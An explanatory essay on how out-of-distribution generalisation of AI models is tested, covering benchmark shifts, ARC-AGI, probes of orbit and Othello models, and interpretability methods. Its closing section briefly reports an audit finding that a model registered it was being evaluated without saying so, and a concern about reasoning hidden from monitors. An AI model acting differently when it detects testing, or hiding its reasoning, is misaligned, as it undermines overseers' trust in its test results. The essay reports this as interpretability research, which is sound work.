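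Compositional tests show a similar spread. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Liška and colleagues, who trained 5,000 small recurrent networks on a task that required combining lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a few generalised well. Networks of this design could therefore represent the general rule, but they rarely learned it in training.

Developers can't afford to train their largest models a hundred times. They can repeat the much cheaper fine-tuning stage, as McCoy and colleagues did, but that won't reveal differences that arise from the main training.

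### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues asked whether ordinary test accuracy still predicts accuracy on shifted data when the models differ more widely. They trained over 3,000 models, from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training image to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from the training population and on shifted data, then plotted the two against each other.

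On many datasets the models fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. With the invented values a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test drops to 63% after the shift, and one that scores 95% drops to 87%, so the better model stays ahead. Training longer, using more data or changing the settings moved models along the same line.

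Two of the shifts came from WILDS, a benchmark with distribution shifts from real applications. In FMoW, its set of satellite images, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. After the conversion to the bell curve, the line explained 98.4% of the variation. In iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, the shifted test photographs come from cameras in new places. The line explained 88.1% of the variation among networks already trained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% among networks trained from scratch.

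The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, which tests whether a model can detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital not included in the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the link between the two scores.

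Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data can do worse on data unlike the training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour partly predicts the label. When many training labels were wrong, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on a test where the labels were correct and colour predicted them less reliably. Accuracy on the two tests rose together, as it usually does, when training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

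The BERT copies are consistent with the upward lines. They all scored within 1.2 points of each other on the ordinary test, and a line through models scoring from 20% to 95% is little help in predicting which of two tied models will do better after a shift. If earlier models followed a line for the same kind of shift, a large lead on the ordinary test is useful evidence that a model will do better after the shift, but a small lead is not.

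### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Some researchers took these lines as a sign that shortcuts rarely matter in practice, because models that gain accuracy from shortcuts would be expected to lose it on shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that most of the benchmarks don't change the shortcuts enough to hurt accuracy.

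Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand to illustrate the problem. In a hypothetical example, the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs. A model that classifies them by background alone scores 95%, while a model that classifies by the animal alone scores 90%, whatever the background.

| How often the background matches the animal | Model that uses the background | Model that uses the animal |
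|---|---|---|
| 95%, the ordinary test | 95% | 90% |
| 93%, a mild shift | 93% | 90% |
| 50%, a severe shift | 50% | 90% |

The two models stay in the same order under the mild shift, so they are consistent with accuracy on the line, even though one has learned nothing about cows. A test can reveal that model's weakness only if the background matches less than 90% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions of this kind for simple models and show that the strong upward line should disappear when those conditions hold, but most leading benchmarks still have it.

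Their argument may also explain an earlier result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with special methods designed to work on new kinds of data. On seven collections of datasets, ordinary training did as well as the special methods when it was carefully carried out. The special methods may not work, or the shortcut may still work on the shifted data, in which case a method that stops a model from using it can't show any benefit.

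An average can also hide a failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some groups by chance, so it matters whether the images in them have anything else in common, and the paper reports that they do.

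A test with a mild shift is the relevant one for a buyer whose photographs differ from the training data about as much as the test photographs do. For that buyer, the model that uses the background may make fewer errors. But the argument of Salaudeen and colleagues counts against the claim that a model with a good score on such a test does not depend on shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests finding tests that do break a shortcut by looking for events that changed the data abruptly, such as a pandemic.

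### Three steps away from the training data

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, October 2026) measured how performance changes as the test data becomes less like the training data. Its puzzles are based on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

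The original ARC puzzles each have their own rule. Nishat and colleagues used programs that generate many puzzles from one rule by varying colours, positions and grid sizes. In one such family, the rule is to join separate horizontal bars into a vertical stack. They fine-tuned three small models and gave them three kinds of test:

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles from familiar families | 54.4% | 32.8% | 21.1% |
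| Trained on small grids, tested on small grids | 68.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on large grids | 24.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Original ARC-AGI puzzles | 3.5% | 2.75% | 2.0% |

On new puzzles from familiar families, the scores were lower than we would expect if the model had stored the answers or fully learned the rules. Scores also varied widely between families. Of 191 families, Qwen3 did well on about 50 and T5Gemma on about 10, while scores on many families stayed near zero. A score of 54.4% therefore does not mean that the model roughly half understands every rule.

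To test the effect of grid size, the researchers retrained the models on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells and tested them on the same families with grids larger than 16 by 16. The rules did not change, but all three models' scores fell by more than 40 points.

Occasional errors in individual cells could explain part of the drop in score on large grids. If a large grid has four times as many cells and errors occur independently in each, Qwen3's 68.5% on small grids would fall to 0.685⁴, or 22%, close to the measured 24.3%. For T5Gemma the same calculation gives 17%, well above its measured 5.9%. The models also did better on large grids after training on them. Qwen3 then scored 65% on large grids and still scored 51.4% on small ones, so training on large grids carried over to small ones much better than training on small grids carried over to large ones.

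Moving to the original ARC-AGI puzzles makes the rules unfamiliar and the puzzles harder at the same time. The scores are inflated because each is the best result from several stages of training, chosen after the fact. The scores on the familiar puzzle families are also slightly inflated because the researchers used those puzzles to choose the training settings.

Nishat and colleagues also found, in a separate comparison, that Qwen1.5-MoE scored 59.0% when it had to write a program that carried out the rule and 33.7% when it had to produce the finished grid. They conclude that the low scores after a shift are consistent with narrow learning but don't prove that a model can't reason abstractly. They tested small models, so the results don't show how the largest ones would do.

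### X-rays and wildlife photographs

*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, a December 2025 study of chest X-rays, found a gain on one test and a loss on another. Berger, Bergau and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma, a model that reads medical images, on worked examples and then trained it further by reinforcement learning. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's reported findings that are correct with the share of real findings it detects. Macro-F1 gives every type of finding equal weight.

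Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on CheXpert, a set of images from Stanford, from 0.282 to 0.346, but lowered its score on images from the NIH from 0.299 to 0.243. The model had not been trained on images from either hospital. Only the CheXpert labels follow the same scheme as its training labels. Berger and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had adapted the model to the labelling scheme.

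The two averages are hard to compare because CheXpert's covers 14 findings and NIH's covers nine. On the nine findings that both tests include, the CheXpert score rose only from 0.264 to 0.274, so most of the published gain came from findings that the NIH test leaves out. The test sets are also small, with about 500 images each. Before any fine-tuning, MedGemma scored 0.362 and 0.243 on the two tests, so reinforcement learning mostly restored the model's original performance.

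Berger and colleagues also tested NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which had much more training of a similar kind. On the nine shared findings, it scores 0.69 on CheXpert and 0.30 on the NIH images. This is strong evidence that the CheXpert score does not carry over to the NIH labels, but not that reinforcement learning caused the drop, because there is no version of the model trained without it to compare.

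*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) describes an even larger drop in ecology. A network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap photographs from 18 US studies correctly identified about 97% of photographs similar to those it was trained on. On other collections from the same region, its accuracy fell to as low as about 36%. A large and varied training set did not guarantee good results in a new place.

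The paper calls most current measures of whether a model will transfer "severely misleading" outside narrow uses. The iWildCam results suggest a more moderate view, because a high ordinary score helped predict which model would do better at new places. But an ecologist cannot tell from a model's rank how many animals it will misidentify. To estimate that, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend testing the model on the user's own labelled photographs.

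Such a test can be fairly small. With 400 independent photographs and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points. The photographs should come from many cameras, since 400 pictures of the same clearing would be little evidence of how the model performs at another. Repeating the test after a change of season or equipment would show whether the change affected the score.

### What is new to a model trained on the internet?

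Whether a test is out of distribution depends on both the test and the training data. A test with sketches is out of distribution for an image network trained only on photographs, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen millions of sketches. For most large models, outsiders know only the test, so they can't be sure whether it is out of distribution.

Image researchers met this problem before large language models made it widespread. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires the test population to be unseen but ignores the pretraining data, which may leak information about that population. Benchmark results have since improved dramatically, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that this may be due to better pretraining rather than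 better methods for handling a shift in the data.

A question can be new to a model even if the kind of question is not. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than the number of tokens in any training set, so the sum of a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly new to the model. But long addition is a familiar kind of task, and the training data may contain thousands of worked examples. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model did not recall a stored answer, but not evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

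For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the test data resemble the training data. A hospital that has tested a model on its own recent patients doesn't need to know whether similar images were in the training data, as long as those particular patients' images were not. It matters when someone claims that a model can learn or reason about things unlike its training data. Testing that claim requires inventing new kinds of tasks.

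### ARC-AGI and the attempt to guarantee novelty

The ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to test models on data unlike their training data. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests. The tasks require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so knowing many facts gives little advantage. The designers do not publish the tasks that decide the ranking, and they have people try them first to show that they can be solved.

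The first two versions of ARC-AGI use grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan the moves. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games.

By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved them all too, but its score depended greatly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets the model keep notes that it chooses to write. Another, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

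| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

More effort per move often lowered the total cost, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also depended on the set-up. A model can therefore score low with the standard harness because it lost track of its earlier reasoning, not because it was unable to work out the rules.

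The foundation announced its 2026 contest results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before, and that the winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which did not have to meet those limits, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter.

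Critics object that ARC-AGI has itself become something to train for. Its public puzzles show what the hidden ones look like, developers can generate thousands more, and high scores can win large prizes. A system could become very good at this family of puzzles without becoming better at learning unfamiliar things in general.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives some evidence for the objection. It describes a small network trained from scratch only on ARC-AGI puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. During training it also saw the example pairs from those puzzles, though not the answers, and Vakde notes that every concept the evaluation puzzles require also occurs in the public training puzzles. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It is not generally intelligent, but it did far better on ARC-AGI-1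 than the language models that Nishat and colleagues had trained on related puzzles.

The contest entries are also built for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the contests' public rankings. The system did not train on the test games, but tested ideas about each game's rules and recorded what it learned. But one selected entry in each contest used a model that Frieder had further trained by reinforcement learning, and much of the work went into fitting the system to the contests.

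This is practice on the test task rather than a leak, and it doesn't make the scores false. The system must still discover the rules of each hidden game, and a stored answer would not help. The scores are therefore evidence that these systems can work out new rules within a familiar type of puzzle, but weaker evidence about types of problem that nobody has practised.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge because the public summary of its training data lacks the detail to show whether OpenAI trained it on similar games. ARC Prize replaces its tests as models improve, which helps for a time. A score on a new version is most informative if the model gets it before its developer has seen any of the tasks, and ideally the model was finished before the designers began writing them.

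## Teaching the model a new task and looking inside it

Testers can rarely be sure that a puzzle is unlike anything in a model's training data. But they can invent a task with new answers, train the model on a few examples and see how it completes the rest. A few examples are always consistent with many ways of completing the task, so the model's answers depend on its inductive bias, and therefore partly on what it learned before.

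The history of astronomy shows why this is useful. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force. Both accounts predict where Mars will be next month, so a test of predicted positions alone can't distinguish them, but only Newton's gives the force on Mars. A model that has learned something like Newton's account should need very few examples to learn to predict forces.

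### The inductive-bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test for world models. A world model is an internal account of the states and laws that produce the data, as opposed to patterns in the data alone. The test, called an inductive-bias probe, has five steps:

1. Postulate a world model, meaning a set of states and a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In a board game, x is the list of moves so far and φ(x) is the position on the board.
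2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. The simplest way is to give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Record what every copy predicts for the same held-out inputs.
5. Compare the predictions with those of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true states.

No single prediction counts as right or wrong, because a few examples don't settle the label of a state that the copy hasn't seen. The probe looks instead at which inputs the copies treat alike. Write m_D(x) for the prediction of the copy trained on dataset D. Two measures then summarise the results:

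R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the share of input pairs with the same state that get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the share of input pairs with different states that get different predictions.

Suppose that a counter starts at position 1 on a line with two positions and can move right, move left or stay. The histories "right, left" and "stay" both end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2. There are four ways to label the two positions, and each gives one dataset. Now imagine a model that makes one mistake. If the last move is "stay", it treats the counter as still being at position 1. After fine-tuning on examples with other histories, its copies predict:

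| Labels of positions 1 and 2 | "right, left" | "stay" | "right" | "right, stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for the two histories that end at position 1 agree in all four datasets, and the predictions for the two that end at position 2 agree in two of the four. R-IB is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Four pairs of histories end at different positions, which makes 16 comparisons across the four datasets. The predictions agree in 12 of them, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16, or 0.25.

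| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 0.5 |
| The model above | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gives every input the same answer | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The oracle's D-IB is only 0.5 because half of the datasets give both positions the same label. The probe needs both measures because, as the last two rows show, a learner that has learned nothing can match the oracle on either one alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures in their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

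For numerical outputs, they measure closeness instead of agreement. They average the squared difference between the predictions for two inputs over all the datasets, then check whether pairs that are close for the oracle are also close for the model.

### A model of orbits that did not learn gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months, and turned them into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. This gave 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

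By the standard of an ordinary held-out test, the model predicted orbits almost perfectly. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. When the model predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were simple linear functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

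Next they asked for a quantity that Newton's law gives directly. The force between a star and a planet is

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the model on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. This test was fairly easy, because the training data included two points from each test system, and the researchers kept only the test points most similar to training points.

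To find the law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance between the planet and the star. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The oracle recovered Newton's law from all five samples without being given it. It based each prediction on the forces in the two training examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. The examples therefore contained enough information for a learner that measured similarity by the true state to recover the law, and the transformer evidently measured similarity in some other way.

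The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the bad predictions and the fact that no single law fitted all five samples. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, it will fit their errors. So the network probably does not compute the cosine of a cosine.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law appears in many texts that such models train on. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the law as well as apply it.

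### Enough of the board to know the legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board with 64 squares, and each move can flip some of the opponent's discs. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. The networks' top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. The researchers also trained the five kinds of network on a simpler task, in which a counter moves along a line with five positions, and there the top choice was always legal.

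| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not trained on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

An LSTM is an older recurrent network, and Mamba-2 is a newer design that also processes a sequence step by step. On Othello, training on millions of games lowered the transformer's D-IB and did not raise its R-IB.

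The researchers then looked for what the networks did use. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. In the probe, the transformer's D-IB was lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for boards with different legal moves (0.63). So the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves, which is enough for predicting legal moves but not for a task that depends on every disc.

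In the same experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three new tasks, such as identifying which colour has more discs. The transformer that had trained on moves reached 95.6% on that task, against 75.4% for one without that training. Its earlier training had therefore taught it a good deal about the board, even though it scored poorly on the probe.

One possible reason is that the probe gives every board an unrelated random label. Making similar predictions for two boards that differ by one disc lowers a model's D-IB but helps it count discs. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on the new tasks. The correlation was about 0.97 for one task but below 0.5 for counting colours, and they compared only a few networks.

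### The reply: bins, noise and a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit model's failure to choices in how Vafa and colleagues set up the model.

The first was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so nothing in the lists shows that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The network has to learn the order from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the published orbit model and looked for a direction in these lists that matched the true coordinate. The best direction had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted in the model's own coordinates became four fuzzy clouds. A network that doesn't represent a planet's position precisely can't compute its distance from the star, and so can't compute the force.

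In smaller experiments with points on sine waves, the part of the coordinate that the map failed to capture followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins makes this part about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. The gains from more data slowed at larger scales, so using fewer bins helped more.

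The simplest solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when the network predicts many steps from its own predictions, and the simulated planet may fall into the star or fly away. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size they tried.

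That still did not produce Newton's account. When the network was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, it encoded the force better, at about 0.999, than the ellipse, at about 0.9.

The reason lies in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

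next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, proportional to the force, bends that line. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a network given only two has to compute something like the force. With 100 positions, it can fit the ellipse and continue the curve. Using 100 positions also made long forecasts more accurate, because one noisy position matters less among 100.

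### What the reply changes

Vafa and colleagues' negative result no longer supports the claim that an ordinary transformer can't learn a physical law from orbits. A few general design choices, none of which builds in the law of gravity, were enough to change what the network represented. Researchers should check whether the data format made the task needlessly hard before they treat a failed probe as evidence of a limit of a whole class of models.

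Their main point still holds, because the orbit model predicted almost perfectly but did not apply what it had learned to forces. Its score was therefore not evidence that it had learned Newtonian mechanics. Even the improved network relied on ellipses until the researchers reduced the number of past positions it could use. They knew to do this because Newton's equation needs only two positions, but someone looking for an unknown law would not have that information.

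The reply also used simpler data, in which every star has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. In the original data, the stars' masses varied tenfold. A network that remembers only two positions can't compute how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls, so it could not predict those orbits.

Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-fitting network as effectively memorising its training distribution. That seems too harsh, because fitting ellipses also predicts orbits that were not in the training data. It is a general rule for predicting the paths of single planets, and a shortcut only if the task is mechanics, just as the two-column adder's procedure is a shortcut only if the task includes longer numbers.

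Finally, Vafa and colleagues trained the model on a new task, whereas Liu and colleagues read quantities from its internal activity. Liu's group did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is still unclear whether the network with the short memory would learn to predict forces from a few examples.

### A readable quantity may go unused

Liu and colleagues used linear probes, the most common tool for looking inside a network. To use one, a tester runs many inputs through the model without changing it and records the activations, the numbers each layer passes on. The tester then fits a weighted sum of these numbers to a known quantity, such as the force, and checks the fit on new inputs. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about that quantity in a simple form.

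Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. When the carry-dropper adds 27 and 35, a linear probe that reads the digits 7 and 5 can detect the carry from their sum, but the program ignores the carry and returns 52.

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found something similar with pictures of block towers in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* They trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, each on 10,000 pictures for one of four related tasks, and then tested every version on all four. In the first task, the model judged whether a tower with a displaced top block was stable. In the second, it said how far to move that block sideways to centre it. In the other two, it had to move a block that lay on the floor beside the tower, either sideways only or sideways and up.

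The table gives the results after fine-tuning on correct answers. It shows accuracy for the first test and a score out of 20 for the others.

| Trained on | Judge stability | Move top block | Move floor block sideways | Move floor block sideways and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 96.9% | 12.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Move top block | 62.4% | 20.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Move floor block sideways | 59.6% | −0.1 | 20.0 | −5.0 |
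| Move floor block sideways and up | 50.6% | −0.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 |

Every version nearly mastered the task it was trained on, but few did well on any other. The last version succeeded at moving the floor block sideways, as expected, since that task is half of the one it was trained on. Some of the failures come from the answer format. A score of −5 means that the scoring program could not read the answer, and a model trained to give one number may keep doing so when the task requires two.

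In the most telling failure, a model with a perfect score on either moving the top block or moving the floor block sideways got about zero on the other task. The format doesn't explain this, because both tasks require one number, the distance to the centre, and differ mainly in how large that distance is.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had expected learning by trial and error to help, as it seems to help children. They trained other versions by reinforcement learning, with a reward for building stable towers, but these did not transfer reliably either. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the version trained by reinforcement learning to judge stability was right 60% of the time (about ±10 points), which is hardly better than guessing and below the human average.

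Even before this training, linear probes could predict a tower's stability from the model's activations far more accurately than the model itself could judge it. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that the model had the competence to solve the task but did not turn it into performance. The probe results may overstate that competence. The researchers note that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to reveal whether a tower is stable, so a probe would succeed on any network that preserves those pixels.

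Teaching a model a second task gave better evidence of shared knowledge. An earlier model in the same family, first trained to move the top block, learned to judge stability in fewer steps than one without that training. So it had learned something useful for both tasks, which the tests without further training did not reveal. The researchers tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters and trained only small sets of added weights, so larger models or fuller training might transfer better.

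Probes can also miss errors in how a model predicts change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. These systems keep an internal state and predict how it will change after each action. The researchers compared the state a system predicted several steps ahead with the state it computed on reaching that step.

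Some systems earned high rewards even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps. In a controlled demonstration, the researchers added errors to the predictions but left the encoding of the current state intact. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the rewards fell. The researchers also removed the learned controller from one of the real systems, so that it planned with its predictions alone. When the system had learned from images, its reward dropped sharply on two of the three machines, because the controller had been making up for a poor model of the machine.

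### Changing the activity to see whether the answer changes

To find out whether a model uses a quantity, testers have to change that quantity inside the model. Suppose an adding program appears to store the carry in one place. If the tester switches the carry off during 27 + 35, the program should return 52 instead of 62 if it uses the stored carry. If the tester switches it on during 42 + 35, the program should return 87 instead of 77. If the answers stay the same, the program either ignores the stored carry or has another copy of it.

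Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used such interventions to study how language models do short sums. Their main subject was Llama3-8B, and they found similar results in three other models. None had received special training in arithmetic. The basic experiment, known as activation patching, works like this:

1. Give the model "21 + 17 =" and save its activations.
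2. Give it "226 − 68 =", but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the probability moves from 158, the answer to the second problem, towards 38, the answer to the first.

If the probability changes a lot, the component matters for the answer. This test showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and that the later layers then produce the answer there. A linear probe gave consistent results, since it could recover the answer accurately only at that position and only from layer 16 onwards.

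Nikankin and colleagues next checked whether these components were sufficient. They replaced the activations of everything else with averages and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. For example, if this strength were 1 for the whole model, 0.2 with averages replacing everything, and 0.97 with only the chosen components working normally, those components would explain (0.97 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 96%, of the model's behaviour. These values are invented, but the researchers also found an average of 96%. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each type of calculation.

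Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when a number falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to types like these.

Several of these rules together can solve a problem that none could solve alone. For 226 − 68, for example, one rule might favour numbers from 150 to 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

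To test whether the rules cause the answers, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. It did not drop to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

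The method lies between stored answers and a general rule. It gives right answers to many sums that the model has probably never seen, but nothing guarantees that the partial rules will lead to the right number every time. When the models made mistakes, plenty of rules still applied, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues also followed one model through its training and found that the rules built up gradually. They saw no sign of a different method early on, or of a sudden change like the one in the small modular-addition networks.

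These findings cover numbers up to about 1,000, which these models read as single tokens. The researchers point out that a model that reads each digit separately might learn to carry. The models had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how a current model adds when it can write out its working. Because people chose the types of rule to look for, the description may leave out patterns that nobody would think of.

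### How far inspection reaches in late 2026

Researchers can describe the whole procedure a small network uses for the one task it was trained on, and substantial parts of how a larger model does short sums. They can't do the same for how a leading model answers the questions in a broad benchmark. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

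Anthropic's interpretability team, which for years had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read a model's activations directly more urgent. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A tester who reads only the written steps may therefore miss how the model reached its answer.

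Some newer tools translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry much of its information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output, which matters to anyone who relies on a test score.

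However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful explanations. A fluent description could still be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

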